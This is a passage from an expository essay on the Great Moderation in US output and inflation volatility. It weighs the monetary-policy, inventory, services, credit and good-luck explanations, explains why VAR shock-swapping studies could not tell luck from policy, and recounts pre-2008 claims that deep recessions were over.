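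In his preferred account the curve never moved. The economy could have been at B in the 1970s, but poor policy left it at A, well above the curve, until better policy brought it down to B. In the rival account the central bank always did as well as it could. The 1970s curve was worse and passed through A, and smaller shocks or a more resilient economy then shifted it until it passed through B. Suppose, hypothetically, that inflation and output both have a standard deviation of 3 points at A, while at B inflation's is 1 point and output's is 1.5. These numbers fit both accounts equally well, because they don't show where the curve lay in the 1970s.

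Bernanke therefore turned to the history of ideas at the Fed for other evidence that policy had been inefficient. Many economists and officials of the late 1960s thought that a little more inflation would permanently lower unemployment, and they often considered unemployment of 4 percent or less easy to sustain. They also doubted that monetary policy could do much about inflation, which they blamed on unions, oligopolies and the prices of oil and beef. Because unemployment stayed above the level they thought sustainable, they did not suspect that the economy was overheating and blamed outside forces for inflation. Blaming outside forces, in turn, gave them no reason to revise their view of sustainable unemployment. The Fed let inflation build up, periodically tightened policy to reduce it and then loosened again, which made output volatile as well.

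His more original argument was that better policy can look like smaller shocks or a sturdier economy, so statistical studies understate policy's role. He described four ways this could happen.

Low and stable inflation may change how people behave. Unstable inflation distorts decisions about spending, investment and inventories, and people used to it review their plans often. When prices are steady, they do so less often, and the economy probably becomes more stable. Economists would see this as a structural change, although a change in policy had caused it.

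Some apparent shocks may be effects of monetary policy. Economists may record a surprise rise in wages or prices as a shock when workers and firms were reacting to the central bank's earlier actions or to what they expected it to do. Bernanke cited work by Robert Barsky and Lutz Kilian, who argued that loose monetary policy had made the large oil price rises of the 1970s possible.

Better policy may also help the economy absorb outside events, much as Greenspan had suggested. Suppose oil prices rise by half. If firms expect inflation and pass the cost on, consumer prices might rise by 2 percent. If firms expect stable prices and think they would lose customers by raising their own, consumer prices might rise by half a percent. The rise in oil prices is the same in both cases, but the economist measures a shock to consumer prices a quarter as large in the second.

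Finally, expectations may change on their own, as in the self-fulfilling inflation that Clarida and colleagues described. People who are unsure what inflation rate the central bank wants have to guess from recent experience, so a burst of inflation raises their expectations for years. A rise in expected inflation pushes prices up and output down, much as an oil shock does, and such rises should become rarer when people trust the central bank.

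These arguments weaken the statistical case against the policy explanation, but they also make that explanation harder to refute, because its defenders can credit policy for any evidence that shocks became smaller. Bernanke conceded that several of the channels remained "largely theoretical possibilities" and that nobody had tested them rigorously. He also acknowledged that volatility fell rather suddenly after 1984, and that the change in monetary policy may not have been sharp enough to cause this. He had himself presented evidence that even in 2004 the public's expectations of inflation were not as firmly anchored as the Fed would like. He also noted that output was quite volatile in the 1950s, when inflation was stable, although its volatility was declining.

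Labonte adds further objections. Monetary policy works on the business cycle, so it should lengthen expansions and make recessions shallower, but growth also became smoother from quarter to quarter in the middle of expansions. Germany's central bank had been independent of politicians all along and Britain's became independent only in the 1990s, yet both economies became calmer. When Stock and Watson simulated the years after 1984 with the Fed's old policy, output was about as calm as it had actually been. They credited better policy with only 10 to 25 percent of the moderation in output.

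Bernanke's evidence against luck was mostly informal. He noted that tensions in the Middle East had hardly eased and that financial crises had struck various regions in the 1990s, so the world did not seem to have become calmer. Monetary practice, however, had changed in similar ways in many countries at about the same time. He ended by saying he was optimistic because he was confident that policymakers would not forget the lessons of the 1970s. Those lessons were about inflation, so even remembering them perfectly would protect central bankers only against that kind of mistake, and the crisis of 2008 did not begin with inflation.

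### Leaner inventories

If the calm came from a change in the structure of the economy, it did not depend on people remembering the earlier instability. The most popular structural explanation involved inventories, because they can turn a small change in sales into a large change in production. Suppose a car dealer sells 100 cars a month and keeps two months' sales, 200 cars, in stock. If sales drop to 90, the dealer needs only 180 cars in stock, and so orders 70 that month, which is the 90 sold minus the 20 no longer needed. A 10 percent fall in sales has cut production by 30 percent. If computers and faster deliveries let the dealer keep only half a month's sales in stock, the same fall in sales reduces the order to 85 cars, and production falls by 15 percent.

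The evidence for the inventory explanation seemed promising. McConnell and Perez Quiros had traced the 1984 drop in volatility to durable goods, where inventories are large, and they and James Kahn later estimated that this factor could account for two thirds of the drop. They argued that better policy or better luck would not be expected to affect inventories. Blanchard and Simon found that inventories had once risen in booms and fallen in slumps, amplifying the cycle, but had begun to move the opposite way, dampening it. Labonte cites a study by Peter Summers in which inventories became less volatile across the advanced economies.

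Stock and Watson concluded, however, that inventory management could explain neither the timing nor the size of the moderation. They found that the standard deviation of changes in inventory investment, measured against GDP, was only 20 percent lower after 1984, while that of GDP growth was 41 percent lower. This comparison does not rule out the explanation, because inventories that move against sales can steady production even if they vary as much as before. But the new methods spread through industry over many years, and volatility fell within a few. Bernanke cited a similar conclusion by Jonathan McCarthy and Egon Zakrajsek, who thought that better inventory management had reinforced the trend towards lower volatility but was not its ultimate cause.

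### Services and the mix of industries

The output of services fluctuates less than the output of goods, because people can put off buying a car more easily than a haircut and services can't be kept in stock. In Stock and Watson's data, the standard deviation of annual growth from 1960 to 2001 was 3.6 percentage points for goods production and 1.1 for services. An economy that moves from factories towards services should therefore become calmer, as Arthur Burns had predicted in 1960.

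The shift from goods to services had only a small effect on volatility. Suppose an economy produces 50 percent goods, 40 percent services and 10 percent buildings, that growth in buildings has a standard deviation of 6.2 points, and that all three rise and fall together. The standard deviation of total growth is 2.9 points. If 10 percent of the economy moves from goods to services, it falls to 2.6, a drop of about 9 percent. Stock and Watson recalculated volatility after 1984 using the earlier mix of spending and found that the change in mix explained less than 10 percent of the reduction. Labonte cites the economist Andrew Filardo's explanation that manufacturing's share of jobs fell sharply but its share of real output had not fallen much. Andrew Eggers and Yannis Ioannides found a much larger effect when they classified the economy by industry instead of by type of spending.

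A more basic objection to any explanation based on the mix of output is that each sector also became steadier. After 1984 the standard deviation was 30 percent lower for goods, 27 percent lower for services and 33 percent lower for construction. The changing mix could account for at most some of the difference between those declines and the 41 percent decline for GDP as a whole. The 1970s are also hard to explain this way, because volatility rose that decade even though the economy was continuing its long move towards services.

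Vasco Carvalho and Xavier Gabaix revived the idea in 2013, in *The Great Diversification and Its Undoing*, by looking at how heavily the economy depended on a few volatile industries. They calculated what they called fundamental volatility:

σ = √(sum over industries of (sales / GDP)² × (the industry's own volatility)²)

Carvalho and Gabaix measured the volatility GDP would have if the only shocks were separate ones to individual industries. The variance depends on the square of each industry's sales as a share of GDP, so large industries matter far more than small ones. An industry with a volatility of 10 percent contributes 4 to the variance if its sales equal 20 percent of GDP, but only 1 if they equal 10 percent. They held each industry's volatility constant and let only the shares change. The measure fell as manufacturing shrank between 1975 and 1985, and once they accounted for the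 measure, they no longer found a break in the volatility of output.

Holding each industry's volatility constant is a strong assumption, since goods, services and construction had all become steadier. Separate shocks to industries also do not easily explain why so many parts of the economy rise and fall together, so Carvalho and Gabaix needed a further model for that. Still, theirs is the structural explanation that fits the later data best, and it gives the least support to claim 3. The change in the economy's structure was real, but it reversed, and fundamental volatility went back up when the financial sector grew.

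Another structural change was that rich economies came to use less oil for each unit of output, so a given rise in its price did less harm. *The great moderation: good luck, good policy, or less oil dependence?* gives lower oil use and good luck a major role in the moderation of GDP, and attributes most of the moderation in inflation to better monetary policy. Stock and Watson also found that policy had a larger effect on inflation than on output, as did Lubik and Schorfheide.

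### Easier credit

Households that can borrow do not have to cut spending as soon as their income drops, and firms that can borrow do not have to halt investment in a bad quarter. If lenders had made credit more widely available, consumption and investment should both have become smoother.

Housing is the best example. Until the 1980s, Regulation Q limited the interest that American banks could pay on deposits. When market rates rose above the limit, savers took their money elsewhere, mortgage lenders ran short of funds and housebuilding collapsed. The government then phased out the limits, and lenders increasingly bundled mortgages into securities and sold them to investors, which gave them a source of money besides deposits. According to Labonte, the standard deviation of annualized growth in housing investment fell from 24.4 points before 1984 to 11.2 afterwards. Because housing is only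 about 4 percent of the economy, a typical swing in housebuilding moved GDP growth by about 1 point before 1984 and by less than half a point afterwards. Greenspan listed the end of Regulation Q, the sale of mortgages as securities, adjustable-rate mortgages and wider access to home loans as possible reasons for the change.

In 2006 Karen Dynan, Douglas Elmendorf and Daniel Sichel looked for links between financial innovation and steadier consumer spending, housing and business investment. They used fairly simple statistical techniques and concluded only that financial innovation was among the likely contributors to the calm. Stock and Watson had suggested a similar link for consumers and especially for housing, but concluded that neither changes in financial markets nor changes in inventories matched the timing and size of the moderation.

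The main difficulty for the credit explanation was evidence on individual households. If easier credit had let people smooth their spending, the spending of a typical household should have become steadier, but Labonte mentions evidence that it had become more volatile. In 2008 Steven Davis and James Kahn compared volatility in the whole economy with volatility among firms and households, and found no sign that households faced less uncertainty about their earnings or consumption than before. Total consumption can become steadier even if each family has as many bad years as before, provided that families stop having them at the same time, because one family's bad year then offsets another's good year.

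Credit steadies spending only while lenders are willing to lend, and it leaves the borrower with a debt. A family that borrows while unemployed spends more during that time and less afterwards. If many families have borrowed against their houses and house prices fall, they may have to cut their spending at the same time.

In August 2008 Labonte still thought recent events supported the explanations that implied the calm would last. Housing had slumped, the financial system had been in turmoil for months and oil had reached a record price, yet GDP had kept growing in the first half of the year. He wrote that few people would call these shocks good luck, so either a more flexible economy or timely policy had probably absorbed them. The investment bank Lehman Brothers went bankrupt six weeks later. Many economists came to blame the crisis on the mortgage market that Greenspan had credited with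 steadying housebuilding, particularly the sale of risky home loans as securities.

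## 1998 to 2009: the luck explanation, and why the data could not decide

Most econometricians who estimated the causes of the moderation attributed the largest share of it to luck, meaning smaller shocks. They used variants of one method, which combines the shocks of one period with the propagation of another to estimate how volatile the economy would have been. By 2009 other economists had shown that the method can give the same answer in an economy where luck played no part.

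### Swapping shocks between periods

Stock and Watson's model of growth, inflation, the federal funds rate and commodity prices is a vector autoregression, or VAR, which extends the one-variable autoregression to several series. With one lag and no constant, the equation looks much as it did before:

X(t) = Φ·X(t−1) + u(t)

Here X(t) is a column of four numbers, one for each series, and u(t) is the column of forecast errors. Φ is a grid of 16 numbers that show how much each series last quarter affects each series this quarter, so it describes the propagation. Σ is a second grid, which contains the variances of the four forecast errors and the covariances between them, so it describes the shocks.

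If one keeps substituting the equation into itself, X(t) becomes a sum of all the past forecast errors, each passed through Φ once for every quarter since it occurred. Errors in different quarters have no connection with one another, so their variances add up:

Var(X) = Σ + ΦΣΦ′ + Φ²Σ(Φ²)′ + …

where Φ′ is Φ with its rows and columns exchanged. Σ is the contribution of this quarter's errors, ΦΣΦ′ is what remains of last quarter's, and so on. With a single series the sum is the variance of e times 1 + b² + b⁴ + …, which equals the variance of e divided by 1 − b², as in the earlier formula. The swap then takes three steps:

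1. Estimate Φ and Σ from the data for 1960 to 1983, and again from the data for 1984 to 2001.
2. Check that the formula roughly reproduces the actual volatility of each period.
3. Recalculate the volatility with the Φ of one period and the Σ of the other.

Growth became steadier almost entirely because later shocks were milder, and Stock and Watson concluded that the 1990s would have been almost as volatile as the 1970s if the shocks of the 1970s had struck again.

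The result for inflation was less clear. The standard deviation of its yearly change fell from 1.52 to 0.57. The later shocks alone would have brought it to 0.95, and the later propagation alone to 0.92. Either change alone accounts for more than 70 percent of the fall in variance, so the two shares total well over 100 percent, and the method cannot show which change mattered more.

Stock and Watson had only 71 quarters of data after 1983 from which to estimate the full model, which had four lags and 17 coefficients in each of its four equations. They therefore reran the swap for growth with six lags, monthly data, a first period ending in 1978 and several other changes, and nearly always got the same result. The exception came when they measured commodity prices by the producer price index for crude materials. The later shocks then cut the standard deviation of growth from 2.76 to only 2.13,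 instead of 1.48, and smaller shocks alone explained 56 percent of the fall in variance instead of 97 percent.

Ahmed, Levin and Wilson (2004), in *Recent U.S. Macroeconomic Stability*, used a VAR and also measured how much cycles of different lengths contribute to the variance. If only the shocks shrink, the contribution of every length falls by the same proportion. In the one-variable autoregression, for example, halving the shocks cuts each contribution by three quarters. Lowering the carry-over b from 0.5 to 0.2 instead cuts the contribution of the longest cycles by about 60 percent and raises that of the shortest by more than half.

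Ahmed and colleagues found that smaller forecast errors accounted for much of the decline in the volatility of output, and called good luck the most likely explanation. They gave better policy and business practices a larger role in calming consumer prices than in calming output. An earlier version of their study gave a little more weight to propagation than Stock and Watson did, a difference Stock and Watson traced mainly to the same index of crude materials.

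### What the shocks were

A VAR can show that forecast errors shrank, but not why. A surprise fall in growth can come from an oil price rise, an unexpected move by the Fed or a bad harvest. To get closer to the causes, Stock and Watson took several kinds of shock that other economists had estimated separately. They compared the size of each before and after 1984, and calculated how much of the fall in the variance of four-quarter growth these changes could explain.

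| Shock | Standard deviation after 1984 as a multiple of its earlier value | Share of the fall in the variance of growth |
|---|---|---|
| Surprise moves in monetary policy, compared with 1960–1983 | 0.50 | 10% |
| The same, compared with 1960–1978 | 0.76 | 0% |
| Taxes | 0.83 | 2% |
| Government spending | 0.94 | 3% |
| Productivity | 0.75 | 15% |
| Commodity prices | 0.73 | 18% |
| Oil prices | 2.80 | −12% |

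Oil prices fit the luck explanation poorly. Oil price shocks are the best-known example of bad luck in the 1970s, but quarterly changes in the price of oil were nearly three times as volatile after 1984, because the price also fell sharply at times. If nothing else had changed, growth should have become more volatile. Even by James Hamilton's measure, which counts only rises above the highest price of the past year, oil shocks were about as large after 1984 as before.

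The shares in the table cannot be added up because the estimated shocks are correlated, so their contributions overlap. Stock and Watson judged that the shocks together left perhaps three quarters of the fall unexplained.

To estimate the effect of better policy, they needed a model in which they could change the Fed's behaviour and nothing else. Their model had an equation in which spending depends on the real interest rate, another in which inflation depends on expected future output, and a Taylor rule that looks a year ahead. They fixed in advance three numbers on which economists disagree: how strongly spending reacts to interest rates, how strongly inflation reacts to output, and how much weight firms give to the future when they set prices.

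With Stock and Watson's preferred numbers, the Fed raised its rate by 0.75 points for each point of expected inflation from 1960 to 1978, and by 1.75 points after 1984. When they put the earlier policy into the later economy, the standard deviation of growth rose from 1.41 to 1.67, still far below the model's figure of 2.54 for the period before 1979. Putting the later policy into the earlier economy lowered it only from 2.54 to 2.41. By these two calculations, better policy explains 18 and 14 percent of the fall in variance, respectively.

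The answer depended on the three fixed numbers. If interest rates have no effect on output within the quarter, policy explains about 6 percent of the fall. If firms give the future a weight of 0.9 instead of 0.5, policy explains 67 percent of the fall by one calculation and all of it by the other. Stock and Watson set that case aside because it also implied that the Fed after 1984 raised its rate by more than 5 points for each point of inflation, which is implausible. Still, their estimate of policy's effect is lowest where people in the model look ahead least, and the later criticism of the method was about how people look ahead.

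In the published chapter, Stock and Watson attributed 10 to 25 percent of the moderation to better monetary policy, 20 to 30 percent to smaller shocks to productivity and commodity prices, and 40 to 60 percent to smaller forecast errors of unknown origin. In their 2002 working paper, policy's share was 20 to 30 percent and the other two shares were the same. Their 2003 paper *Has the Business Cycle Changed?* confirmed that volatility had declined in most of the G7.

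### Letting the economy change at any time

Stock and Watson's swap assumes a single break at the start of 1984. Other economists used the data to estimate what had changed and when. Benati and Surico (2007) listed five VAR studies of the United States that supported the luck explanation in *Vector Autoregression Analysis and the Great Moderation*, but they doubted the result.

In *Time Varying Structural Vector Autoregressions and Monetary Policy* (2005), Giorgio Primiceri modeled inflation, unemployment and a short-term interest rate, letting both the coefficients and the sizes of the shocks drift from quarter to quarter. He then replaced the Fed's policy rule throughout the sample with the one he had estimated for 1991 and 1992, under Alan Greenspan. The simulated paths of inflation and unemployment were almost identical to the actual ones.

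In *Were There Regime Switches in U.S. Monetary Policy?* (2006), Christopher Sims and Tao Zha let the economy jump between a few regimes instead of drifting, and compared versions of the model in which different parts could change. In the best-fitting version, only the sizes of the shocks changed. Among the versions in which coefficients could also change, the best limited those changes to the monetary policy rule. Its policy regimes matched the periods in which most observers thought policy had differed, but the differences were too small to explain the rise and fall of inflation.

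Alejandro Justiniano and Primiceri went beyond VARs in *The Time-Varying Volatility of Macroeconomic Fluctuations* (2008). They estimated a large model of households, firms and a central bank, holding its structure constant and letting the size of each shock vary over time. They found that most of the decline in volatility came from smaller shocks to investment, but this did not establish what those shocks were. In such a model, an investment shock could represent a change in technology or a change in how easily firms can borrow. If it was the latter, the model may have treated the spread of easier credit as good luck.

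These studies improve on the simple swap because they don't require the economist to choose a date. But they share its main weakness, because they all measure luck by the size of the disturbances their equations leave unexplained.

### What a small model leaves out

In this literature "luck" is mostly a residual. Stock and Watson attributed roughly 60 to 90 percent of the moderation to luck, but they could link only 20 to 30 percentage points of that to specific shocks. The rest was a fall in forecast errors that they could not explain. Bernanke argued in 2004 that better policy might account for some of this unexplained part.

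In *Explaining the Great Moderation* (2008), Domenico Giannone, Michele Lenza and Lucrezia Reichlin objected that the models included too few series. When they repeated the swap, small models again pointed to smaller shocks, but in models with more series the change in propagation explained the decline in the volatility of growth.

A hypothetical economy shows how this can happen. Suppose growth depends on its own shock, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and on half of last quarter's change in orders, which has a standard deviation of 2 and which nobody can forecast. Then firms learn to smooth production, and growth comes to depend on only a tenth of the change in orders. An economist whose model includes orders sees the coefficient on orders fall from 0.5 to 0.1 and the shock's standard deviation stay at 0.5. An economist whose model omits orders counts their effect as part of the forecast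 error. The standard deviation of that error falls from √(1² + 0.5²), or 1.12, to √(0.2² + 0.5²), or 0.54. It halves, as it did in the American data, though no shock has become smaller.

It is not clear how much of the actual moderation works like this. Stock and Watson tried replacing commodity prices in their policy calculation with a single index that summarised their 168 series, and the results hardly changed. Larger models are also harder to estimate. In a model with 20 series and four lags, each equation has 81 coefficients, more than the 71 quarters of data Stock and Watson had after 1983. Economists can estimate such a model only by adding assumptions that keep most of the coefficients close to values chosen beforehand. But if the conclusion depends on how many series the economist includes, it is weak support for a forecast.

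### How a change of policy can look like smaller shocks

Benati and Surico's doubts began with Britain. Until the mid to late 1970s, most British officials and academic economists thought that interest rates had little to do with inflation, and governments tried to control it by limiting wages and prices. Britain adopted an inflation target in 1992 and made its central bank independent in 1997. Few changes in monetary policy are clearer, but when Benati fitted a VAR with drifting coefficients to British data, the results indicated that luck had produced the calm and policy had contributed very little. He and Surico found this hard to believe. The change in thinking might have coincided with calmer times by chance, so their disbelief proves nothing by itself, but it was a good reason to test the method on an economy whose history they knew.

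The reason a VAR can go wrong shows up in a much simpler economy than theirs. The central bank sets the interest rate at φ times inflation, and savers require a real return r(t) that varies over time. (All figures are deviations from normal.) The interest rate must equal expected inflation plus the required return:

φ·π(t) = expected π(t+1) + r(t)

The required return follows r(t) = 0.5·r(t−1) + ε(t), where ε(t) is the true disturbance and always has a standard deviation of 1. Suppose that inflation is some fixed multiple k of r(t). People then expect inflation next quarter to be 0.5·k·r(t), so φk = 0.5k + 1, and k = 1/(φ − 0.5). Substituting this back gives the behaviour of inflation:

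π(t) = 0.5·π(t−1) + k·ε(t)

Policy affects only k. A disturbance of 1 point raises inflation by 1.67 points in the quarter it arrives if φ = 1.1, and by 0.83 points if φ = 1.7. Inflation then fades by half each quarter under both policies, because the required return fades at that rate.

In this example, the central bank's change of policy causes the whole moderation, and the disturbances stay the same. An economist who fits an autoregression to inflation before and after the change nevertheless finds a carry-over of 0.5 in both periods and estimated shocks half as large in the later one. The shock-swapping method therefore attributes the whole moderation to luck, because the standard deviation of inflation is 0.96 with the later shocks and 1.92 with the earlier ones, whichever period's propagation the economist uses.

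The effect is immediate because people look ahead. They know how the central bank will respond next quarter, so they expect less inflation, and inflation rises less today. In a VAR, as in the one-variable equation, anything that happens within the quarter is counted as part of the shock. The economist Robert Lucas warned in 1976 that statistical relationships change when policy does, because people's expectations change. Econometricians had looked for such changes mainly in the coefficients, but the changes can also appear in the forecast errors.

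Benati and Surico used a standard model with output, inflation and an interest rate. They took the Fed's behaviour before and after 1979 from the estimates of Clarida and colleagues, changing one number slightly, kept the disturbances the same size and excluded sunspots. Switching from the earlier policy to the later one cut the variance of the VAR's forecast errors by 65 percent for inflation and 84 percent for the output gap. The carry-over of inflation from one quarter to the next rose only from 0.61 to 0.66. They simulated 10,000 histories of 100 quarters under each policy. When they swapped the shocks between the two policies, the low volatility followed the shocks, as it had in the American data. A stronger response to inflation also reduced forecast errors when the central bank had obeyed the Taylor principle all along.

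These large effects depend partly on the numbers chosen for the model. Benati and Surico, in *VAR Analysis and the Great Moderation*, estimated a similar model on American data and found smaller effects. Without sunspots, the change of policy lowered the variance of the forecast errors by about 16 percent for inflation and 26 percent for the output gap. With sunspots before 1979, it lowered the standard deviation of inflation from 7.65 to 1.12 and that of the output gap from 2.87 to 1.88. But in simulated histories with sunspots, tests detected a break in the size of the forecast errors in fewer than 40 percent of cases, even at a lenient threshold, while in the American data the break in GDP was significant at the 1 percent level. A change of policy alone could have produced a break like the one in the data, but in this estimated model the break would usually have been harder to detect.

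Benati and Surico's stronger result concerns the effect of giving one period the other period's policy. In their estimated model without sunspots, the output gap has a standard deviation of 1.88 under the new policy, and a return to the old policy would raise it to 2.17. They calculated the exact VAR that each policy implies and put the old interest-rate equation into the new VAR, as econometricians did with real data. This raised the standard deviation only to 1.92, about a seventh of the true increase. For inflation, the same method showed a slight fall in the standard deviation, although the old policy would raise it from 1.12 to 1.21 in the model.

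The swap fails because it replaces only one equation. The others still describe households and firms that expect the new policy to continue, so the calculation returns the central bank to its old policy without changing anyone's expectations. More data would not help, since Benati and Surico used exact VARs, not estimated ones. In the version published in the *American Economic Review*, Benati and Surico (2009) still conclude that such exercises assign a minor role to better policy even in an economy where only policy changed.

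Fabio Canova, who had co-written some of the VAR studies, replied that Benati and Surico's experiment was at fault. Their samples were short, and their old-policy economy contained an extra variable that a three-series VAR omits, which he took to be expected inflation. Canova and Luca Gambetti had added measures of expected inflation to VARs for the United States, and the results hardly changed. Benati and Surico answered that the missing variable could be any of an unlimited number of combinations, so failing to find it with one candidate shows little.

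Canova's own calculations helped their case on sample length. He had worked out how much data an economist would need under each policy to detect changes in the model's coefficients. The interest-rate equation needed at least 120 quarters, the inflation equation 410 and the output-gap equation 2,300, or 575 years. Real studies had about 80 to 100 quarters for each period.

Benati and Surico wrote that smaller forecast errors do not help decide whether luck or policy caused the moderation. Their simulations removed much of the evidence against the policy explanation, but they provided no evidence for it and did not claim to have shown that policy was the cause.

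### What each explanation predicted

If smaller shocks explained most of the calm, volatility would rise whenever the shocks grew again, and the models could not predict when that might be. Stock and Watson expected the part of the moderation that came from policy to last as long as the policy did, but they estimated that this part was small. If the shocks had returned to their old size and only the effect of policy had remained, the standard deviation of four-quarter growth would have been about 2.5 or 2.6 points, compared with 2.7 before 1984 and 1.6 after. They ended the chapter with what they called an unsettling conclusion, that the calm "could well be a hiatus before a return to more turbulent economic times."

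If better policy explained most of the calm, large disturbances were still hitting the economy but it was absorbing them, so the calm should last as long as the Fed kept responding firmly to inflation. The models behind this view assumed that response was permanent. As Benati and Surico report, Troy Davig and Eric Leeper objected that people in such models treat the new policy as the only one possible, although "if regime has changed, then regime can change." Kim and Nelson's model of volatility had also assumed permanence in much the same way.

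The economists who had measured the moderation most carefully therefore gave little support to claim 3, that the change would last. Five years before the crisis, Stock and Watson acknowledged that it might not, and the critics of their method had shown only that a more durable cause was still possible.

A large shock would distinguish the two explanations better than any further analysis of the old data, because the economy should absorb it if the policy explanation was right, while volatility should return if the luck explanation was right. But both sides were forecasting the standard deviation of growth and inflation, and neither had estimated how deep the worst recession could be. Settling their dispute would still have left claim 4 open.

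## 2001 to 2007: from smaller fluctuations to the belief that deep recessions were over

By 2007 many economists, officials and bankers took it for granted that deep recessions in rich countries were over, despite the lack of evidence. Few of them wrote this so bluntly, and there were conditions in the statements that critics later quoted most often.

Blanchard and Simon made the clearest academic forecast. In 2001 they were "reasonably confident" that longer expansions were "here to stay", which is claim 3, that the change would last. In the same paragraph they allowed that a recession might come soon, and one began that March. They also said they were not claiming that the "New Economy" (the fashionable name for an economy transformed by computers) had abolished the business cycle.

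They had real evidence for their forecast of how often recessions would come, but they knew much less about large shocks. They fitted a model in which an ordinary shock hits the economy every quarter and an extra, larger one hits it with probability p. They could not reject the hypothesis that p was zero, and they found no sign that it had fallen over time. They concluded that the calm did not come from a shortage of large shocks. If they were right, the calm was not evidence that large shocks had become less likely, and their paper did not support claim 4, that severe downturns had become rare.

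Several economists who discussed the paper at the Brookings Institution had doubts. Benjamin Friedman counted the shocks in the equation that were larger than 0.9 percent, the average quarterly growth rate, and found 58 from 1947 to 1984 but only four from 1985 on. Each of the nine postwar recessions had included at least one negative shock of that size, so he thought the lack of large shocks explained a good deal. He also remarked that people had foretold the death of the business cycle "as often as the coming of the messiah". Robert Hall warned against inferring a decline from a small sample, because volatility had also fallen between 1875 and 1929 and then shot up. George Perry noted that growth was probably fast in the late 1960s, so a model like this one would have made the 1970 recession look extremely improbable.

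### Lucas on preventing depressions

In January 2003 Robert Lucas, a Nobel laureate at the University of Chicago, gave the presidential address to the American Economic Association. The published text, *Macroeconomic Priorities*, states on its first page that the "central problem of depression prevention has been solved, for all practical purposes", and that it had been solved for many decades.

Lucas does not mention the drop in volatility around 1984 in his address, although critics later treated this sentence as the height of the overconfidence that the moderation produced. His benchmark is the whole period since the war, including the turbulent 1970s, and the sentence leads into the question of how much better off people would be if governments smoothed the economy even further.

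To answer it, he imagined a person whose consumption fluctuates around a rising trend, and asked what percentage increase in consumption, λ, would make up for the fluctuations. The calculation is simplest if a person's wellbeing in each year equals the logarithm of consumption. Someone who consumes a steady amount A has wellbeing log A. If consumption instead fluctuates around the same average, and its logarithm has a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, average wellbeing is log A − σ²/2, because a bad year hurts more than an equally good year helps. Raising consumption by λ in every year adds approximately λ. The increase that makes up the loss is therefore

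λ = ½σ²

Lucas estimated λ, the fraction of their consumption that people would give up to be rid of the fluctuations, as half the variance of consumption around its trend, multiplied by a number γ that is larger for people who dislike risk more. Economists mostly used values of γ between 1 (the logarithmic case) and 4. American consumption from 1947 to 2001 had a standard deviation around its trend of 0.032, so with γ at 1, λ is about 0.0005, or one twentieth of 1 percent. Someone who spends $40,000 a year would pay about $20 a year to be rid of the fluctuations. With γ at 4, they would pay about $80.

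Lucas spent most of the address considering why this figure might be too low. Thomas Tallarini had put the cost of fluctuations at 10 percent of consumption by assuming that people dislike risk as much as the high returns on shares seem to imply. Lucas replied that nobody had found such extreme caution in people's choices of insurance or occupation. Per Krusell and Anthony Smith had allowed for differences between households and estimated that removing fluctuations would bring an average gain of about 0.1 percent, but 4 percent for poor people without jobs. Lucas also thought that better policy could remove at most 30 percent of the variability. He concluded that further stabilisation was worth less than 0.1 percent of consumption, while ending taxes on capital income might be worth 2 to 4 percent.

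The sample for these estimates contains no depression, so they measure the value of smoothing ordinary fluctuations in a country that already prevents depressions. Suppose that once in 75 years a slump holds consumption 20 percent below trend for five years. In the logarithmic case, preventing it would be worth about 1.5 percent of consumption every year, nearly 30 times Lucas's first figure. Part of the difference is that preventing a slump also raises average consumption, which Lucas's smoothing leaves unchanged. Lucas noted that estimates of the cost of the 1930s would be much higher than his own. He thought stable growth in money and spending was a major reason for the postwar calm, and he gave part of the credit to the economists who had guided policy.

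Lucas asserted a narrower form of claim 4 than people remember. He was talking about depressions on the scale of the 1930s, and his argument assumed that governments would keep doing what had prevented them. When Time magazine later asked whether he had updated his view, he answered, "Why don't we wait until the recession/depression actually arrives?" In the recession that followed, American output fell far less than it had after 1929. His argument was weakest in calling the problem "solved", because the only evidence in the address that it would stay solved was that no depression had occurred since the war.

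### What officials said

Officials were confident in the calm mostly because they trusted institutions. Gieve (2009), in *Seven lessons from the last three years*, described the consensus he had found in 2006, when he became a deputy governor of the Bank of England. It held that the right way to run an economy was to have an independent central bank with an inflation target, a government that balanced its budget over the cycle and a single financial regulator. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) called the British system of financial regulation a model for others. Research that the Bank published at about that time found that the years since 1992 had been, "to date", the most stable in recorded British history. The words "to date" limit this finding to claim 1, that fluctuations were smaller in the sample.

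Politicians were less careful. In his budget speech of March 2007, Gordon Brown, then the British finance minister, said that the country would never return to the old boom and bust. In the United States, Labonte first issued his briefing for Congress in April 2007. He wrote in its summary that, according to a body of research, the record expansion of the 1990s and the unusually mild recession of 2001 were not a coincidence. That research was mainly about the size of ordinary fluctuations. It could explain why expansions lasted longer, but it offered little explanation of why the 2001 recession was mild.

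A better reason for confidence was that policymakers had already come through several crises. Equitable Growth's *The Great Depression and the Great Recession in the North Atlantic* (2015), a lecture by the economist Brad DeLong, lists eight between 1970 and 2000, including the stock market crash of 1987, the East Asian crisis of 1997 and the end of the dot-com boom. According to DeLong, the Federal Reserve handled each well enough to keep unemployment from rising by more than two percentage points. But even if the Fed had a one in ten chance of failing each time, it would have had a 43 percent chance of coming through all eight. The eight successes are therefore consistent with a failure rate that would be alarming in an institution on which the whole economy relied.

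### Earlier announcements

Economists had announced a milder business cycle before. In *Progress Towards Economic Stability*, an address he first gave in December 1959, Burns (1969) observed that the United States had gone more than 25 years without a financial panic or a deep depression. He attributed this to changes in the structure of the economy. In the recession of 1957 to 1958, output fell by 5.4 percent, but people's income after tax fell by less than 1 percent because tax bills shrank, unemployment benefits rose and companies kept paying dividends. Burns expected these changes to last, making the business cycle less disruptive for the next generation than it had been for his own.

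Burns wrote that his analysis supported the view that future recessions would be milder on average than those before the 1940s, and that it "supports no more than this". He warned that a future recession could still be longer and deeper than any since the war, and he mentioned the rapid growth of consumer and mortgage debt as a possible complication. DeLong goes further than Burns did when he says Burns's main point was that a slump like the one after 2007 was not a realistic possibility.

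By the late 1960s the American expansion had lasted longer than most economists had expected. An international conference met in April 1967, and its proceedings appeared in 1969 as *Is the Business Cycle Obsolete?* Zarnowitz (1972), in *The Business Cycle Today*, reports that the general answer was no, though the participants agreed that declines had become smaller and shorter. A recession began at about the end of 1969. Around then, the economist Paul Samuelson joked that the NBER had "worked itself out of one of its first jobs, namely, the business cycle". Gordon (1986), in *Introduction*, recalls the joke and then describes the severe recessions of 1974 to 1975 and 1981 to 1982. The later one was, by almost any measure, the deepest since the war.

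Burns's forecast about averages held through these recessions, which were still much milder than the depression of the 1930s. His warning about a single bad recession was just as sound, but optimists in the 1960s and after 2000 gave it less attention.

### The dissenters

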